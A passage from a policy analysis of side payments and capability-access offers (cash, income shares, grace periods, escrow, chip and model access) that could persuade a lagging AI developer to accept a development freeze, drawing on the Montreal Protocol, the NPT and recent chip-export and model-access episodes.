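The payment has to cover the laggard's loss without exceeding the leader's gain. In the earlier example of a freeze at 75 and 25 percent of control, any cash payment between 0.51 and 0.69 met both conditions.

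The leader could also pay with a share of its future AI income. If all the value of control came as money, the laggard would need at least 17 percent of what the leader's frozen share was worth, and the leader could afford up to 23 percent. But governments want control partly for security, which they can't pay out as money. If only half of the value came as money, the laggard would need at least 35 percent of the leader's income, and the leader could afford up to 47 percent.

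An ownership stake brings similar income, and the holder can also vote or sell.

The fourth instrument is a grace period, which gives the laggard extra time before the rule applies to it. If the leader's share of control falls steadily from 75 percent to 50 as the 12-point gap closes, a laggard that depends on diffusion would reach a division it could accept after about four months of grace. The leader would be worse off than in a race if the grace lasted much longer than six months. A grace period costs the leader no money, and the leader can't later take back the capability the laggard has gained. However, the laggard uses the time to build more dangerous systems.

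### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and aerosols. It let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay their cuts by ten years. In the meantime, they could increase their use up to that level.

India and China still refused to join. They used very little per person, but expected many more of their citizens to buy refrigerators. If both had reached the permitted 0.3 kilograms per person, they would have used about 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world used in 1986. Without India and China, the industrial countries' cuts would have achieved much less.

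India and China asked for money and for the technology to make substitutes, arguing that the rich countries had caused the damage. In London in June 1990, the parties set up a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of doing without the banned chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if India and China joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

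The ten-year delay had been on offer since 1987, so it wasn't enough by itself. The money probably made the difference, but the treaty also restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, and the two effects are hard to separate.

The United States had opposed the fund until shortly before the London meeting, partly because it feared a precedent for climate change. But the Environmental Protection Agency had estimated the treaty's long-run benefits to Americans at about $3.6 trillion and the costs at $21 billion, so the $240 million was easy to afford.

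Rich and poor countries hold equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and a decision needs a majority of each group. In 1999 the committee agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production over ten years, in annual instalments that depended on verified cuts. Apart from small amounts for medical uses, China stopped production in 2007 and India in 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline.

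Payment didn't end cheating. In 2018 and 2019, scientists reported unexpected emissions of one CFC and traced a large part of them to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

The ozone bargain was easier than an AI freeze would be, for two reasons. First, India and China wanted refrigerators, which could run on other chemicals, so accountants could work out the cost of switching. A more capable AI system has no known substitute. Second, making more CFCs didn't give any country power over another, whereas building more capable AI could.

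### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, offered a different kind of compensation to countries that agreed to do without nuclear weapons. It recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and called for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The nuclear powers also promised to pursue disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

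Many recipients think they have received only part of what they were promised. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped developing countries use nuclear methods in medicine, farming and power generation, but it depends on voluntary contributions for much of this work. Developing countries have complained for decades that suppliers restrict exports of sensitive technology too tightly. They also objected in 2008, when the main suppliers agreed to trade with India. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it obtained much of the reward without accepting the obligation.

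One benefit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised was cheap access to nuclear explosions for peaceful uses such as digging canals, which turned out to be worthless when governments lost interest in the idea. A laggard that accepts payment in kind runs the same risk.

The complaints about disarmament are more serious. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000, and the nuclear powers cite this as progress. But all of them are modernising their weapons, and none has set a date for giving them up. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it.

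The recipients also gave up some of their leverage. The original treaty ran for 25 years, so its members had to decide in 1995 whether to renew it. They extended it indefinitely and so could no longer threaten to let it expire. Arab governments went along partly because of a resolution calling for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, which has still not been created.

Even so, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most members were never close to building a bomb, and they benefit when their neighbours don't build one. An AI laggard a few months behind the leader would give up much more by stopping, and would be less patient with a leader that didn't keep its promises.

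### Three proposals for sharing the gains from AI

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The firm's obligation would depend on its profits as a share of world output:

| Profits as a share of world output | Portion of the profits in this band that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
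| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, owes $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profits. At today's world output of roughly $120 trillion, a firm would owe nothing until its annual profit exceeded about $120 billion, which is well above Anthropic's annual revenue.

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause to help people who lose their jobs to AI, reduce inequality, keep societies stable and strengthen the norm that AI should benefit everyone, not to win acceptance of a freeze. The money would go to humanity broadly rather than to the signing firm's competitors, and it would depend on breakthroughs that a freeze would prevent. A laggard that stopped today in return for a share of the windfall might wait a very long time for it.

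The clause could still make a race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds it to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which firms compete by neglecting safety. In the earlier example, the two teams' capabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, and each regarded the other's victory as no better than disaster. Suppose they value money given to good causes at 60 percent of what it would be worth to the winner. The formulas then give these results:

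| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 32% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 87% | 100% | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Both teams do best when they pledge almost everything, because neither then has much reason to take risks to win. A pledge of 10 percent, about what the firm in the 2060 example would owe, changes almost nothing. In this design, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm would give away its profits alone.

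*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers a wider range of payments. It distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing the money they earn. Companies could distribute the money themselves, or governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid. Governments and companies could also contribute to an international fund, or a public body could buy shares in AI companies and pass on the dividends. The report sets no amounts or start date, but it recommends beginning with low-risk projects such as digital infrastructure in poorer countries.

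Dennis and colleagues suggest that the leading countries could promise other countries a share of the gains from AI if those countries refrained from risky AI programmes of their own. Winning such restraint is one of several purposes of sharing the benefits. The promise comes close to a side payment for a freeze, but mainly for countries that aren't yet at the frontier. Dennis and colleagues warn that payments to rival powers would raise greater political and security problems. They also doubt that voters would be generous, since only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

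Much of the other work on benefit sharing also concerns countries with little AI of their own. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) worry in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that billions of people could miss out, especially in the Global Majority (most of the world outside the West). Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China already influences who receives the benefits. A fund for poorer countries might win their support for a freeze, but it would give China little reason to stop.

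The model in Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would let rivals buy shares in the leader. One or more companies would build AGI under government rules, and people and governments everywhere could own shares in them. In his illustration, investors from any one country could hold up to 20 percent. Shares with more votes might be available only to citizens of countries that agreed to a framework for responsible AI.

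Under this plan, the laggard first has to pay for its stake. A 20 percent stake in Anthropic would cost $300 billion at the company's November valuation of $1.5 trillion. If that price already reflected Anthropic's prospects, buying the stake would not compensate the laggard. The stake becomes a side payment only if the leader gives it away or sells it for less than it is worth.

Bostrom thinks shares might make rivals race a little less urgently, but concedes that the chance to invest isn't enough now to make them abandon their own programmes. He suggests that the prospect of gains from the shares might persuade them to do so if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

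### Why the leader might stop paying

A laggard that stops in return for ten years of payments needs a reason to expect that the leader will still pay in the ninth. Its bargaining power comes from its ability to resume racing, which weakens if its researchers leave and its data centres age during the freeze. The leader can then save money by paying less.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how an expected shift in power can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Two states divide a stream of benefits every year, and either can go to war to try to take all of it. A state that expects to grow stronger needs its rival not to attack now, so it promises generous payments later. But once it is stronger, it can insist on better terms. The rival foresees this and fights while it still has a good chance of winning.

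Let *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) be what each side can secure by fighting in year *t*, where side 1 is the one growing stronger. *B* is the total value of the benefits to be divided, and *β* is the weight both sides put on next year relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down if

*βM*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

The left side measures how fast power is shifting. The right side is the surplus the two parties save by not fighting. A larger surplus can offset a faster shift.

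In Powell's simplest case, with a single shift in power and very patient states, war occurs if the weakening side's chance of winning will fall by more than *w*/(1 − *w*), where *w* is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. Racing can replace war in this formula. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent in a race and 2 percent under a freeze, racing destroys about 3 percent of the expected prize. The laggard should refuse any freeze that would cut its chance of winning a later race by more than about three percentage points, whatever the leader promises. If the risks are 40 and 10 percent, racing destroys a third of the expected prize, and the laggard can tolerate a drop of up to 50 points.

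So promises are least useful when the parties see little danger, which is also when a laggard is most likely to demand payment. A laggard that thought the leader might break its word would ask for more to make up for the risk. In the earlier example, if the laggard put the chance of payment below 74 percent, it would ask for more than the leader could gain.

A freeze doesn't necessarily weaken the laggard, though, because the time it needs to catch up shrinks if it keeps adding computing power. Gan contrasts this with the shifts in power that Powell describes, since the visible gap stays the same. A laggard that keeps its chips and staff can therefore threaten to resume if the money stops. But these also make it easier to cheat, so the leader will want to limit them. Tighter limits would leave the laggard less able to rely on the leader's promises.

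OpenAI's history shows how such a promise can weaken as the sum at stake grows. The company once capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. Dennis and colleagues mention reports that it planned to drop this arrangement to attract investors. It dropped the arrangement in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company instead.

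### Payment in advance, escrow, instalments and ownership

Payment in advance removes the risk that the leader won't pay, but the laggard could take the money and continue development in secret. Suppose an agreement leaves the leader with 60 percent of control. By Gan's formulas, an advance payment of 0.36 from the leader would raise the laggard's payoff from complying to what it would be with equal shares.

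| Payment | Shortest catch-up time at which the agreement holds | Last month at which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 months | 2.9 |
| 0.36 in advance | 12.2 months | It can't start |
| 0.36 only if the laggard complies | 7.2 months | About 17 |

Paying the laggard up front doesn't make it less tempted to cheat, and it leaves the leader with less to gain from the agreement, so the leader will pay for less monitoring. The same sum works far better if the laggard loses it by cheating. But if the leader promised more than about 0.45, it would gain so little from the agreement that it would itself be tempted to cheat.

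In escrow, a third party holds the money until inspectors confirm that the laggard has complied. In January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion in frozen Iranian assets to an Algerian account at the Bank of England. Algeria released the money once the 52 American hostages had left Iran. Both sides must trust the custodian. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, so China would be unlikely to accept an account in New York or London.

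Instalments limit what either side can lose at one time. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia. Over the first ten months, Russia would supply fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for Ukraine's power stations, and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to help pay for the exchange. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

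Small steps also have some support in theory. Powell discusses a result by Fearon on states bargaining over territory that makes its owner stronger. The states never fight if each small concession shifts power only slightly, but they may fight if one concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts it suddenly. By analogy, a laggard should close its data centres one at a time, with a payment for each, rather than all at once.

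The most valuable instalment shouldn't come last. In October 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and, around 2003, two modern reactors. The oil often came late, partly because Congress was reluctant to pay for it. The freeze lasted eight years, until the deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. By then builders had barely begun the first reactor.

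The ozone treaty also protects developing countries that can't meet their obligations because promised help has fallen short. Such a country may notify the other parties, who then can't begin proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case. An AI agreement could similarly suspend the laggard's duties if the leader missed a payment, though suspending a freeze would be more dangerous than delaying a cut in CFCs.

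If laggards own shares in the leading company, they receive dividends along with the other shareholders, so nobody has to decide each year whether to pay them. But the leader's government could tax the company heavily, force foreigners to sell their shares or nationalise it. Bostrom suggests treaties against expropriation and spreading data centres across several countries, which could seize the ones on their territory if the leader's government broke its promises. Several countries could also hold cryptographic keys to the data centres, which would run only as long as enough of the keyholders agreed.

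Shares that nobody can take away have the same weakness as payment in advance, because the laggard keeps them even if it cheats. One answer is to transfer them gradually. If the laggard received a 2 percent stake in the leader each year for ten years, it would risk losing the remaining shares by cheating, and the leader couldn't take back those it had already transferred.

### Paying for a rush to the deadline

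A firm or country that expects to be paid for stopping an activity has a reason to do more of it first. This effect has been measured in the case of carbon credits for a waste gas called HFC-23. Factories that make a common refrigerant also produce HFC-23, which warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying the gas and sell those credits to companies in rich countries.

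In 2007 Michael Wara estimated that destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million, while buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for the resulting credits. Some factories could earn more from the credits than from the refrigerant. To prevent abuse, the rules admitted only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, and limited how much gas each could claim for.

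Factories could still adjust how much waste they made. In 2011 Lambert Schneider found that two of them had produced less HFC-23 during periods when they couldn't claim credits for it, and more when they could. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later found that Russian factories under a related scheme increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits by producing more of it. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013, and in 2016 India ordered its producers to destroy the gas at their own expense.

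If a leader paid laggards for each idle chip, they would buy more chips, and a government with no frontier programme might start one to be paid for closing it. Basing payment on the chips each party had at a past date would prevent this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty used such a date, reserving the status of nuclear power for countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. But a past date is unfair to a laggard that has grown quickly since then, and it doesn't stop a laggard from exaggerating the value of what it gives up, as the factories did with their waste. A fixed sum, agreed once, leaves less room for exaggeration than a price per unit.

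### When money isn't enough

Some laggards may refuse any sum that the leader could afford. The gap between 0.51 and 0.69 is only 0.18, so no deal would be possible if the laggard valued its pride or independence at 0.18 more than the example allows for. India went without most nuclear trade for more than three decades after its 1974 test rather than join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons.

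Bostrom expects a similar problem with AI. A country might continue its own programme even if it owned a large part of the leading American AI developer and trusted the United States to respect its shares, because it could still fear that the US government would refuse to sell it the best systems. Dividends wouldn't help it defend itself. He also notes that some governments and people want to be ahead of others, so making everyone richer wouldn't satisfy them.

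Ukraine received its reactor fuel, but not the security it was promised. In December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Any government asked to give up a source of military power in return for assurances will remember this.

A laggard that worries about security may value restrictions on the leader more than money, as Japan valued the ban on new Pacific fortifications in 1922. An AI leader could agree not to use its best models in cyberattacks or weapons, and let inspectors check how it used them in its data centres. The leader would give up part of the advantage it hoped to preserve, but the laggard would have less to fear from staying behind.

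## Offering access to models and chips

Some laggards need computing power more than money. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. A leader could offer such a laggard *capability access* instead of cash, which means letting it use or hold the leader's models, chips or computing power.

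Sharing access may also take less from the leader than it gives the laggard. In the earlier example of a freeze at 75 and 25 percent of control, the laggard needs at least 0.51 to sign, and paying in cash takes that full amount from the leader. But two countries can use the same model at once. If the laggard's hospitals and factories run on the leader's best model, the leader gives up only the computing power and perhaps some exports. This advantage over cash disappears if the laggard uses the model for its army or its own AI research, because it then gains control that the leader loses.

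### Five forms of access

The table starts with the form of access that narrows the capability gap least.

| Form of access | What the laggard gains | What it could keep or copy | Can the leader withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model | The leader's public model, for its firms and citizens | Outputs, which it can use for distillation | Yes, within hours |
| Privileged use of restricted functions | Stronger abilities, such as finding flaws in software | Outputs, including any flaws it has found | Yes, within hours |
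| Chips under monitoring | Computing power for its own models | The chips, if it expels the inspectors | Rented chips, yes. Sold chips only wear out |
| A seat in a joint project | The leader's methods and a say in what comes next | Whatever its researchers have learned | The seat, but not the knowledge |
| Possession of model weights | The model itself | The model itself | No |

The order can change with the details. The laggard that depends on diffusion has about 4 percent of the leader's chips and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. If the leader sold it enough chips to reach 16 percent, the laggard's own research would double in speed, and it would catch up in a little over eight months. By Gan's formula, access to a hosted model would help the laggard just as much if the extra outputs doubled its rate of diffusion. Hosted access therefore protects the lead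 only if the leader can prevent most distillation.

With the leader's model weights, the same laggard would catch up immediately, provided it had enough chips to run the model. But it wouldn't learn from them how to build the next model, and if the race resumed, the leader would be almost six points ahead again after five months. Taking part in a joint project closes the gap more slowly but improves the laggard's own research, so over several years it could be worth more than the weights.

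Access that the leader can withdraw protects the leader's lead but makes the laggard dependent on the leader. Suppose hosted access is worth 0.8 to the laggard if it lasts and nothing if the leader soon cuts it off. The laggard should then refuse the freeze if it thinks its chance of keeping access is below about 64 percent. This commitment problem also affects promises of money, but with access it gets worse as the laggard's economy comes to rely on the model.

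Sharing weights doesn't require such trust, because the laggard keeps them whatever the leader does later. However, the leader would lose too much by giving away its best model. If the leader's share of control fell from 75 to 50 percent as the gap closed, as in the grace period example, it would be below the 57.4 percent the leader needs.

The leader could hand over an older model instead. On the same assumptions, both sides would prefer the freeze to a race if the laggard ended up between about 3.6 and 5.8 points behind. A model that scores 95 would meet that condition, and the leader had such a model two and a half months ago. But the laggard could remove the model's safeguards or pass it on to others, and nobody could take it back.

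### Who could use Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic began offering Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to about 50 organisations, most of them American. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* lists Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries, but no country in Africa or Latin America.

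Most of the new users were companies that run infrastructure, such as banks, power suppliers and telephone networks, but they also included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic excluded China, as it does from its other models. Its representative told the US Senate that since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities (Chhabra, 2025). OpenAI has a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which reduces refusals for security professionals who verify their identity.

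On 9 June Anthropic released a newer version, Mythos 5, to a few partners and a more restricted one, Fable 5, to everyone. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers.

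The government was worried about a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide. As of 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

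Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, such as the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, but that ENISA was cut off. A laggard that accepted hosted access in exchange for a freeze would have to trust the leader's government as well as the company. In this case, the government took a model away from its allies in one afternoon over a weakness that the company considered minor.

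### Chip sales to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the rule that followed in January capped sales to China at half of what American customers received, required the chips to be tested in the United States and imposed a 25 percent tariff on them as they passed through the country.

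By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved sales of 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent received permission for all 150,000 it wanted. Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of roughly 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

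Far fewer chips arrived, partly because China didn't let them in. In July an American official called exports so far "minimal". *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing was approving deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent one at a time, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

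Then the American supplier, Nvidia, said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping H200s to China, even those that Washington had approved. It gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips there in the previous quarter. The US government still permits the sales, and Bessent said that older chips needed no further restrictions.

Rented computing power has become harder to get too. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), under the rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly equivalent to 760 H200s. Data centres already renting out more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements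 On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The department had previously advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export.

### Exports to allies

American policy towards friendly countries has also changed repeatedly. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies could buy chips almost freely, China and Russia could not, and most other countries fell in between. The rule also covered where companies could store the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

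In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote packages of American chips, models and software abroad. His administration also leads Pax Silica, an AI supply-chain agreement that Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). But the November rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials feared the chips would end up in China.

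None of these arrangements offers access in return for restraint. Anthropic gave organisations access to Mythos so they could defend their software, Nvidia sold H200s for profit, and the US government wants allies to buy American technology rather than Chinese. Chinese companies that bought H200s didn't have to promise to train smaller models or train them more slowly. No leading company or government has publicly offered a rival access to models or chips in return for stopping AI development.

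### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group of countries that would make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits with members that would otherwise miss out, and to stop non-members from undercutting the rules, partly through export controls. Countries that broke the rules could lose their membership, and with it their access to advanced chips and models.

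The threat would be serious because the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. The benefits could include subsidised use of frontier models, computing power reserved for a country's own needs, and cash. O'Keefe suggests the recipients should take the lead in deciding what they want. He also warns against giving them anything they could keep after breaking the agreement, such as chips or model weights. He prefers access that the leaders can withdraw, but he doesn't say how to reassure a country that fears losing it unfairly.

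Members would have to meet safety standards, but they wouldn't have to stop developing AI. The scheme could support a freeze or a ceiling if members wrote one into the standards. It suits countries that import all their chips and have no frontier laboratory, since they would give up little. China is a harder case. O'Keefe acknowledges that the scheme would be much weaker without China if China built an independent chip industry.

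In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a similar coalition, whose members would share chips freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. It would start with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and the Chinese government is unlikely to accept that condition for buying chips.

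### A seat in a joint laboratory

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines restrictions on chips with a joint project. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. The United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs together, in a partnership of governments and companies.

For France or South Korea, joining an allied laboratory might be worth more than running a national programme that is unlikely to reach the frontier. But the laboratory would give China another reason to race, because China would face a larger and better-funded rival.

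A joint laboratory that included China would be real compensation for the laggard. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, is a precedent. China contributes about 9 percent of its cost and, like the other members, has access to all the knowledge the project produces. Fusion is much easier to share, though, since a working reactor wouldn't give one member military power over another. If a joint AI laboratory collapsed, the Chinese researchers would take home what they had learned, and the United States couldn't take that knowledge back.

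### Copying, misuse and lost leverage

Distillation is the most immediate objection to sharing hosted models. Chinese laboratories already copy a good deal through ordinary accounts. If a treaty gave Chinese users generous access, the leader would find it harder to tell copying from heavy use, and might hesitate to block suspicious accounts for fear of seeming to break the treaty. A joint laboratory would add opportunities for theft, because more people would work near the weights.

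The recipient may also use what it receives against the leader. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. About 31 percent of the chips that Washington approved for Chinese buyers were for four companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, although three of them weren't formally on its list at the time.

Checking the buyers has proved difficult. The New York Times found an empty building at the address of one buyer, New Matrix, in an industrial park near Beijing, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. An agreement that allowed chips only in inspected data centres would be safer than selling them to companies.

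Amodei objects to chip sales mainly because they narrow the gap. At Davos in January he compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*. Selling chips before negotiating a freeze would also weaken the leader's bargaining position. If the sales led the laggard to expect 45 percent of control from a race instead of 40 percent, the payment it needed to accept the 75/25 freeze would rise from 0.51 to 0.70.

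The objection applies to chips sold without conditions, not to chips delivered only while the laggard complies with a freeze. Washington has so far asked mainly for money in return. A quarter of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would be $600 million, far less than a credible Chinese promise to slow down might be worth.

### Would the laggard build its own anyway?

Supporters of access reply that a country without access to models and chips has the strongest reason to build its own. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chip makers. If China came to rely on American chips instead, Washington could threaten to cut off the supply.

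China's behaviour supports only part of this. Anthropic points out that Beijing was spending heavily on its chip industry for years before the controls began, so exclusion can't be the original cause. Permission to buy H200s didn't persuade Beijing to depend on them either. Chinese companies wanted many more than they could get, and an executive at one called the effect of American supplies "huge, really huge", but the government kept most of the chips out. Nvidia's halt in November probably convinced the government that it was right.

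Access that the leader can withdraw is therefore a weak incentive for China, unless it comes with something lasting, such as the weights of an older model. Such access may be enough for a country that could build a modest programme but would rather not pay for one. If that country suddenly loses access, as European users of Mythos did in June, it has more reason to build its own programme.

Britain made a similar calculation after the Second World War. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and their government expected to keep sharing the results. In August 1946 Congress banned such sharing, even with allies. Five months later British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb, using what their scientists had learned in America. Britain might have wanted a bomb anyway, for prestige, but losing access removed the main alternative to building one. Britain tested its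 first atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share its nuclear secrets again.
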